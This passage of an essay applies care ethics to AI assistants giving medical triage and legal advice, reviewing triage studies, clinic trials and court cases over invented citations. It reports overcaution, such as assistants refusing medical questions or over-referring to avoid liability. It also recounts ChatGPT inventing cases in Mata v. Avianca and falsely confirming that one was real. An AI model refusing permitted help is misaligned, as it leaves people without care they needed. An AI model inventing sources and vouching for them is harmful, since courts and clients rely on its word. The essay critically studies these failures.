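Bennett mentions a fourth possibility, "good enough" care, as one verdict that Tronto's account allows on care that falls short of her ideal. Like Bennett's own degrees of care, it needs a definite threshold. For health advice, a sensible minimum is that users do better than they would without the service, and that the provider has removed the errors it can reasonably find and fix. The first assistant fails this test if its maker could have offered the second. The second might pass for the original 1,000 people but fail for the more cautious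 ones, who already recognise 45 of the 50 emergencies on their own. A provider therefore has to find out who its users are before it can call its advice good enough.

### Whether scarcity excuses a wealthy provider

A volunteer with a first-aid certificate runs a weekly clinic in a village without a doctor. She misses things a doctor would notice, but we probably wouldn't blame her. Tronto's exception for inadequate resources seems meant for people like her.

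An AI company may serve the same village, but it can hire dozens of doctors to check its answers, while the villagers can't reach even one. Their poverty may explain why they accept poor advice. If the advice is poor because the company skipped an expensive test, though, the villagers' lack of a doctor doesn't excuse it.

Some errors may persist however much the company spends, because nobody yet knows how to prevent them, and there the company is in much the same position as the volunteer. The company also didn't close the nearest hospital. If we demanded that it either match a doctor or withdraw, it might withdraw, and the villagers would be worse off. It would be better to demand that it keep spending what it reasonably can on preventing errors, because each improvement reaches every user.

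Barnhart also worries that chatbots may make governments complacent. Officials could point to the villagers' phones and put off paying for a clinic, while richer people continue to see doctors who use AI as an aid. This is the bad faith Tronto warned about. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* concedes that AI alone will not reopen a closed hospital.

The worry is plausible, but Barnhart presents it as a risk, not as something that has already happened. It is also a stronger reason to build clinics than to take away the chatbot. He recommends avoiding ChatGPT Health for triage until it reaches an established accuracy threshold. In the 1,000-person example, waiting would protect the 6 but leave the 16 at home.

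One of Barnhart's own examples shows how hard it is to know what caution requires. A patient who can't afford her medicine asks what happens if she delays a dose. Telling her truthfully that the immediate risk is low might encourage her to ration it. But she may ration something anyway, and a good adviser would tell her which of her medicines she must never skip and where she might get help paying for them.

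### Refusals and needless alarms

An assistant that refuses every medical question never gives wrong medical advice. All 50 people in the example then rely on their own judgment, and 20 of them stay at home with an emergency. The company can report that its assistant made no mistakes, but it has still failed to care for those 20 people if it invited their questions and could have answered them well.

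It could also send everybody to hospital. All 50 people with emergencies would reach help, along with 950 who didn't need it. Some of them would face a bill they couldn't pay, and the 50 might wait for hours behind the rest. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots direct patients to care, treats errors in both directions as harmful, noting that judging a case too urgent can create unnecessary visits, while judging it not urgent enough can delay necessary ones.

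The competent response to an unclear symptom is often to ask a question. In one *CARE-Bench* case, weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while a skipped meal followed by a quick recovery might need only brief advice. An answer that covers both possibilities at length leaves the user to work out how urgent the situation is.

Companies have more reason to fear wrongly reassuring someone than refusing to help, because a person who was wrongly reassured can sue over the conversation, while a person who was refused help will probably never think of suing. Wachter expects lawsuits like Scott Winters's to push companies to make their assistants recommend a doctor more readily. That would be good for people like the 6 if the assistants did it when they had grounds for doubt. If they did it for everyone, users would learn to ignore the recommendation, and those without a doctor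 would gain nothing from it.

Refusing can still be part of good care if the carer maintains the relation, as Noddings recommends. A father might ask at two in the morning about his feverish daughter's rash. Replying only "I can't give medical advice" would not help him. A better reply would admit that an assistant cannot examine a rash, ask whether it fades when he presses a glass against it, and tell him to get emergency help if it doesn't, or if she seems seriously ill either way. It would also give him the number of a nurse line that is open overnight.

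## How reliable medical advice from assistants is

The 1,000-person example used an invented result, in which the assistant recognised 40 of 50 emergencies. In published tests, real assistants have recognised from fewer than half of the emergencies to all of them. Much of this variation comes from which emergencies the researchers chose and how they asked about them.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

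OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 30 medical scenarios that clinicians wrote as short first-person vignettes. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for a total of 60 vignettes. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief.

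The tool had to explain its advice and choose one of four letters: A if the patient could monitor the problem at home, B if they should see a doctor in the next few weeks, C if they should see one within 24 to 48 hours, and D if they should go to the emergency department now.

To set the correct answers, Ramaswamy collected clinical guidelines for each scenario, and he and two other physicians on the team each chose a letter independently. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Half of the scenarios got a single correct letter. The others, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, got two neighbouring letters because either was reasonable.

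The researchers then varied four details: whether the patient was black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient mentioned a problem with insurance, transport or work, and whether the patient added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." This made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 replies in total.

When a case had a single correct answer, the tool did best in the middle of the scale. It was right for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days, but only 35% of those that patients could watch at home. In most of its mistakes about minor complaints, it suggested an unnecessary appointment. It was right for 48% of emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency replies (33 of 64), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

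The explanations show how this happened. In the asthma case, some replies mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the other emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Some replies identified it correctly but still advised waiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises emergencies with a classic appearance but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress.

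The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out. In the vignettes with two acceptable letters, a friend's remark that played the symptoms down or up raised the share of replies with a changed letter from 3% to 13%, although 30 of those 32 replies stayed within the acceptable range.

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to a suicide helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the vignette also included normal blood test results. The researchers say the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, those who had no method of suicide in mind. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggest that it was more erratic than inverted, since it appeared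 in 16 of 96 replies to patients who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 replies to the others.

### What the 52% rests on

The 64 emergency replies came from only four vignettes about two illnesses. The tool made 28 of its 33 errors on asthma. It was wrong in 5 of 32 replies about ketoacidosis (16%), and all five errors came in the version that included laboratory results, some of which were reassuring. One of the journal's reviewers objected in the published *Peer Review File* that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

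After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. Across all six emergencies, it made 33 errors in 192 replies, or 17%.

The illnesses tested were not a random sample of those people ask about, so neither 52% nor 17% is ChatGPT Health's overall rate of missed emergencies. The harder two arguably deserve more weight, though. Someone who has been wheezing since breakfast and wonders whether it can wait until morning is more likely to ask an assistant than someone whose throat is closing, who will often call an ambulance without asking anybody.

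### How the format changes the result

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. With the original prompts, the models chose an acceptable letter 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models under-triaged 17% of the time, always in the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four.

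Fraile Navarro and colleagues object to the prompt, which told the tool to rely only on the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Patients don't write like that, so the researchers had the vignettes rewritten in a patient's language without changing the facts, and a physician on the team checked the results. They also let the models answer some of the prompts in ordinary prose, and two language models then assigned a letter to each prose answer.

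| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's language | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

An earlier version of the paper argued that models perform better in natural conversation. The evidence included a newly written asthma case, in which three of the five models chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in prose. With the original vignettes, the effect was reversed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that the general claim does not hold, and they have narrowed the title.

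Allowing free-text answers did not eliminate under-triage, partly because of how the judges scored them. In the symptom-only asthma case, the prose replies told the patient to be seen today, within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The scale has no letter for "today," so the judges, who were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, chose C. In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the replies told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges often scored these replies C too. All the prose answers they scored as under-triage gave same-day advice of this kind.

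So the 50% exaggerates how bad the advice was, but it is hard to say by how much. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

The symptom-only asthma case remains a problem in every format. Even when required to give a letter, the models chose D in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original wording and 2 of 12 with the patient's wording. The physician who audited a sample of the replies thought C was appropriate for this patient, but the three at Mount Sinai had chosen D. All four were judging cases for their own team's study. If C were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's errors would fall from 33 of 64 to 5 of 64, or 8%. The headline result therefore depends heavily on the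 correct answer for asthma, which physicians disagree about.

Conditional advice can be a sensible way to begin a conversation. In about 60% of the prose replies, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the model did not know, and 37% of the prose replies asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one message scores the model's first reply as if it were the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with scripted answers to the model's questions, and admit that their own study lacks them.

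Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have replied to this critique in print, but they had answered similar objections from the journal's reviewers. They said that a fixed format makes replies comparable and leaves less to interpretation. They also argued that tidy, complete vignettes are easier than what patients really type, so the model was unlikely to perform better with real patients. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the model is continually updated.

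### What happens when ordinary people do the typing

In an experiment at Oxford by Bean and colleagues, people who used an assistant for medical advice did no better than people who used their normal sources. The details of the experiment show where the assistants' knowledge was lost.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Each participant received up to two scenarios and could talk to the assistant for as long as they liked. They then chose a level of care and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

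When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

In conversation, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people gave them incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 people had left out something important in their first message. Only 7 of the 16 mentioned more symptoms later.

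Further problems arose when the assistants replied. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, and about a third of their suggestions were right. People were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident." Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

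A good doctor who hears about a headache asks how suddenly it began, because the patient may not know that this matters. Competent care includes getting the right information from a person and giving advice in a form they can use. An assistant that names the right condition 95% of the time from a doctor's summary has considerable medical knowledge, but it isn't very competent if two thirds of its users still fail to identify their condition. Tronto lists attentiveness, competence and responsiveness separately, but an adviser who never finds out what is wrong, or never notices that the patient has misunderstood, lacks the competence to meet the patient's need.

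Developers can easily miss this if they test a model by itself. Bean and colleagues gave the models licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, but these simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult.

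The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache would. The conversations also date from August to October 2024. More than a third of the replies from the newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested included a question, which might draw out some of the missing details. The study would have to be repeated with real people to find out whether the newer models do better.

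### Tests of newer models

Some later results are better than Mount Sinai's. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. In 50 replies each to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 8 (16%) and Grok 11 (22%). A person's safety may therefore depend on which app they use, though the exact rates are uncertain with such small samples.

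In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. They generally identified the cases that needed immediate hospital care, and their errors were more often between routine appointments and monitoring symptoms at home. Half of the vignettes needed the emergency department, so a model that always sent people there would have scored 50%.

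Mental health seems harder for assistants. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT under-triaged cases, treating them as less urgent than they were, in 10% of its replies, Gemini in 16% and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, in 22%. In cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one 12 times out of 30, and the others did worse. An April 2026 test of 15 chatbots, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, all with high confidence.

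These results all come from written cases, but *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes studies of patients who used automated triage tools. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17%. None of the studies reported a serious injury or death caused by the tool, which is mildly reassuring, but such events are rare enough for small studies to miss. The tools also include symptom checkers that work differently from a general assistant.

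Like the Oxford results, nearly all these figures describe models that their makers have since replaced. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini when Mount Sinai tested it, and OpenAI and Google have also released successors to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to today's assistants, which may well do better. The findings about format and communication are likely to last longer, because they concern how people and tests interact with a model.

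Researchers have begun to change their tests accordingly. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes a framework that assesses whether a triage tool asks enough questions and communicates clearly with the patient, as well as whether it is accurate. Its comparison of two tools found trade-offs that a single accuracy score would not have shown. One limitation is that the people who judged the tools from a patient's point of view were young, healthy graduate students.

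### Assistants that advise clinicians

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, where the assistant advises the clinician and the patient never sees it. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most of the patients. Penda built the assistant, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it found no problem. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes the decision.

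*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes from a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

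AI Consult may also have made the clinicians better at their work. In the group that used it, the share of visits that triggered a red signal when the tool first checked the notes fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect and says she would have sent the child home on any other day.

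Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so both organisations had an interest in the result. The physicians judged care from the written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

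*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with the same underlying model. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Three authors work at Penda and none at OpenAI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

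Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Penda's regular audits and already low failure rate left little room for improvement, so the tool might help more in a weaker clinic. Expert reviewers, however, rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as more appropriate.

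Officers in the trial also left good advice unused. A panel reviewed 1,000 red signals and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. So it is difficult to get advice across to trained clinicians too, as Bean and colleagues found with the public. But a clinician is at least in a position to catch bad warnings like these 42, unlike most patients alone at home.

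Clinicians at Penda had to request feedback from an earlier version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. To increase use, Penda made the new version run automatically, adjusted it to avoid interrupting too often, and encouraged staff to use it. Korom and colleagues found that the effect grew after that encouragement began.

### What a care ethicist and a critic can infer

The tests measure competence using vignettes about invented patients, so no one's care failed. The results suggest how often care would fail if real patients with the same illnesses relied on the same advice.

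The Oxford study matters most to a care ethicist because it separates knowing medicine from meeting a need. If the same model can name the right condition for a researcher but leave a member of the public without that answer, a company cannot establish its assistant's competence by testing the model alone. It also has to observe how people use the assistant and what they do next. Penda did much of this before it released the new version, and its experience suggests that competence is a property of the software, training and staff together.

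Care ethicists should not claim too much for the Penda trial, however. It found better notes but no clear improvement in how patients fared, and treating the notes as proof of better care would repeat the mistake of the school administrators who pointed to the timetable.

A critic who thinks competence is only a means can accept all these figures. They show that some tools work better than others and that new versions can remove old faults, as with any other equipment. On the negligence view, moral judgment depends on what a company knew and what it did about it. OpenAI's own benchmark for health models, HealthBench, already included emergency referrals when the company launched ChatGPT Health, so OpenAI could have foreseen that people would ask about emergencies. Since February 2026 it has also known about the asthma case. Releasing later versions without testing them on similar cases would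 be much easier to condemn than the original error.

The critic can also use the disagreement over the asthma patient. If a competent physician can choose C for that vignette, it is hard to call a company negligent because its assistant did the same. This is a good defence against blame, but it does less to settle whether care would have failed. Suppose a real patient with those symptoms followed the advice to see a doctor within two days, and became unable to breathe that night. That patient needed to be in hospital, even if competent physicians would also have chosen C.

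## What invented citations in court show about competence in law

An invented citation is one of the few mistakes by an AI assistant that anyone can confirm by looking it up. Whether a court decision exists leaves no room for the kind of disagreement physicians had about whether the asthma patient needed to be in hospital that night. When an invented citation reaches a court, a judge also has to decide what the lawyer did wrong and how much the lawyer is to blame.

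In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, courts generally have to follow higher courts' decisions on the same question. A lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge that a court has already settled the point, and the reference lets the judge and the other side read the decision. Suppose a landlord's lawyer cites an invented case that allows evictions without notice. A judge who trusts it may evict a family under a rule that no court or legislature ever made. Because that judgment is real, other judges may then follow it.

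### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and thought it was a kind of super search engine.

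According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, rather than asking whether it does. He then asked for supporting cases, and then for more, and ChatGPT made them up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

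Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw anything.

In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got an extension by saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. By this time Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, but he did not tell the court. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The two lawyers admitted where the cases came from only in late May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

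Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. On the same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyers knew or believed. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the document, after which unreasonable conduct would have been enough. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable." But Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist, and he consciously avoided confirming this. LoDuca had lied about his vacation. He had also made no inquiry at all, which Castel distinguished from making a poor one.

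Clifford's shipowner also avoided finding out the truth, but a court might not find conscious avoidance, because the legal test excuses someone who actually believed that all was well, as he did by the time his ship sailed. He would still be negligent. Schwartz said that he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, but Castel did not believe that Schwartz still thought this by April.

The invented cases may not have cost Mata his lawsuit, since real research might have shown that he had no good answer to the time limit. But he needed his lawyers to find out whether he still had a claim, and they didn't. Castel also listed harms to other people. Avianca paid its lawyers to search for cases that did not exist, the court lost time, and ChatGPT had put judges' names on nonsense.

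Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning. The two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included its text and added links to the cases it cites, some of which led to other fake cases. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both companies replaced the text with an image within a few days.

### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, according to a blog post of the same name (Willison, 2025). The database itself listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, so Charlotin added about five a day over the summer. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100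 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had invented. He also includes some decisions in which one side alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. Each decision counts once, so *Mata* counts once even though his entry for it records ten invented cases.

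These entries do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings rose tenfold and the same share contained invented cases, the number of entries would also rise tenfold, even though the assistants had become no worse. It would also rise if judges and opponents checked more carefully. Nor do the entries show which assistants are more reliable, since most of the American ones involving lawyers do not name the tool.

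Vaquill found that only 116 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. But the database shows that publicity has not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers tried to prevent hallucinations by having the software retrieve real legal documents before answering. Some advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They reported in 2025 that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support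 it, so perhaps few of these errors were invented cases.

Those figures are out of date because the companies have since rebuilt their tools on much stronger models. More recently, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms and so has an interest in the subject, tested AI-written briefs, the documents in which lawyers set out their arguments to a court. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up. They also dropped strong arguments from earlier filings and relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

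These mistakes are failures of competence even when every case in the brief is real. They are also harder to catch than invented citations. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but only a lawyer who knows the client's position is likely to notice that the brief concedes the client's best argument. Invented citations could therefore become rarer while clients kept losing cases they should have won.

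Lawyers' attempts to correct invented material show that the fake citation itself may be a small part of the problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. When the other side complained of invented quotations, he filed a corrected version that had no quotation marks around the disputed passages but still described the cases wrongly. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill.

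### Competence as a professional duty

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, on which American states base their own binding rules, requires lawyers to represent clients competently, with the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. The rule makes no exception for lawyers who mean well. In July 2024 the association applied it to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on using AI.

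English rules are similar. They also require barristers, from their first day of practice, to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them. This is close to the "meta-virtue" that Morton thinks confident advisers tend to lack.

The English High Court applied these rules to two cases in June 2025. Its judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), sets out what each of the court's possible responses requires.

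| The court's response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Referral to the lawyer's regulator | Putting false citations before the court is likely to be enough |
| Order to pay costs that the lawyer caused | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that wasted another party's money |
| Contempt of court | Knowing that the material is false, or having no honest belief that it is true |
| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as deliberately using false material to interfere with justice |

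In one case, a businessman was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million, and his solicitor filed documents containing legal research that the client had done himself, partly with AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who received the documents, so the solicitor was probably not trying to deceive her. The court accepted that he did not know the citations were false and ruled out contempt. It still called his conduct a "lamentable failure" to check his material and referred him to his regulator.

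In the other case, a trainee barrister cited five nonexistent decisions while representing a homeless man who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed his case. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, when it only allowed the council to do so. She denied using AI to prepare the document. The court thought she had either used AI and untruthfully denied it or deliberately included fake cases, so there were grounds to consider contempt. It decided not to pursue this, partly because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence.

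Her defence was that the legal principles were sound and only the citations were wrong. The court said that this missed the point. A judge uses a citation to check what the law is, and can't do so if the case doesn't exist. In a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, a lawyer who had filed 23 fake citations pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that this did not impress the court. Nobody could have known which 90% to trust without checking every citation.

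The High Court looked beyond the trainee to the people around her, much as Tronto looks beyond the mathematics teacher to the administrators. It asked the regulator to examine whether her supervisors had met their obligations, although her chambers denied that they had neglected her. It also referred the solicitor who had instructed her, because he did too little when the council's lawyer warned him that the cases did not exist. The paralegal who passed messages between them was not at fault.

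The court accepted that the law centre the solicitor ran was an overstretched charity, but said this made professional standards all the more important for the vulnerable people it served. The court also gave little weight to the trainee's claim that she lacked textbooks and subscriptions, because she could have searched the National Archives website for free. Shortages like these may be common among lawyers who file invented cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from 2023 to 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. But small firms dominate the American profession, so this does not show that their lawyers are more careless.

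American appeal courts continued to sanction lawyers in 2026, and the lawyers' behaviour afterwards affected the severity of the sanctions. Vaquill quotes several of the orders. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. In *United States v. Farris*, where the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit said that buying a tool from a trusted legal publisher does not remove the risk of error.

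Some courts have also changed their rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule about certifying the use of AI but decided against it. A special rule may add little, since lawyers had to check their citations even before ChatGPT existed.

These rules count against the view that good intentions are enough, because the bank claimant's solicitor was honest and still broke them. They give Tronto less support against the view that only negligence matters. A lawyer who takes reasonable care complies with the rules even if the client loses and his need goes unmet, much like the nephew whom an official website misled about heating payments.

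In the Haringey case, by contrast, the man got what he needed even though his barrister's work was incompetent. The council had given him somewhere to live by the time a judge considered the wasted costs, but the barrister and the law centre still had to pay £2,000 each. Incompetent work can therefore breach a lawyer's professional duty without being a failure of care, which depends on whether the need was met.

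The law comes closer to Tronto's view when it deals with firms. The federal rule that Castel applied makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. English solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. A partner may therefore have to help put right a failure that was not her fault.

### People without a lawyer

In October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database (59%) involved people who represented themselves. The federal rule that Castel applied covers them too, since anyone who signs a court document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. But what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and these people have no legal training and no colleague to ask.

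Sharp retells the case of Mrs Harber, who appealed against a British tax penalty in 2023 and gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that supported her case, none of them genuine. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had produced them, she said it was possible but could not see why it mattered, as there must be other cases like hers. She then asked how the tribunal knew that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied full copies and that anyone could read them on public websites, which she had not known existed.

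Her question was fair, because a real citation and an invented one look the same to a person who does not know where the law is published. The consequences can also be serious. Eight days before the *Mata* decision, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of someone who, without a lawyer's help, had cited two invented cases, and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees and costs.

Anyone can now check for free whether a cited case exists, using a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes. Finding out whether a court has since overturned the case usually takes a paid subscription, though the project is building a free alternative. Checking whether the case supports the argument requires a careful reading, which is hard for a beginner. In another British tax appeal, *Zzaman*, a man who used AI to write his arguments cited real cases, but the tribunal found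 that none of them supported what he said, so confirming that they existed would have wrongly reassured him.

The access argument applies here as in medicine, since many of these people could not have paid a lawyer. The database can't show whether assistants leave them better off on the whole, because it omits people who, for example, used one to write a sound defence and kept their homes.

People whom an assistant wrongly talks out of going to court do not appear in it either. Suppose an assistant tells a cleaner that the deadline for claiming her unpaid wages has passed, when she has another month. She files nothing, so no opponent or judge examines the advice, and like the bus driver she goes without the money. If a lawyer had told her this without looking up the deadline, she could have complained to the lawyer's regulator. But Rule 1.1 binds only lawyers, not the companies that make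 assistants.

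## Whether an assistant can know the limits of its competence

English barristers must recognise the limits of their competence. An AI assistant that did the same would express doubt about answers it was likely to get wrong, and would abstain when the doubt was serious enough. A regulator can discipline a barrister who ignores this duty, but an assistant will express doubt and abstain reliably only if its developer trains it to. How hard that training is depends partly on why models guess.

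### Why models guess

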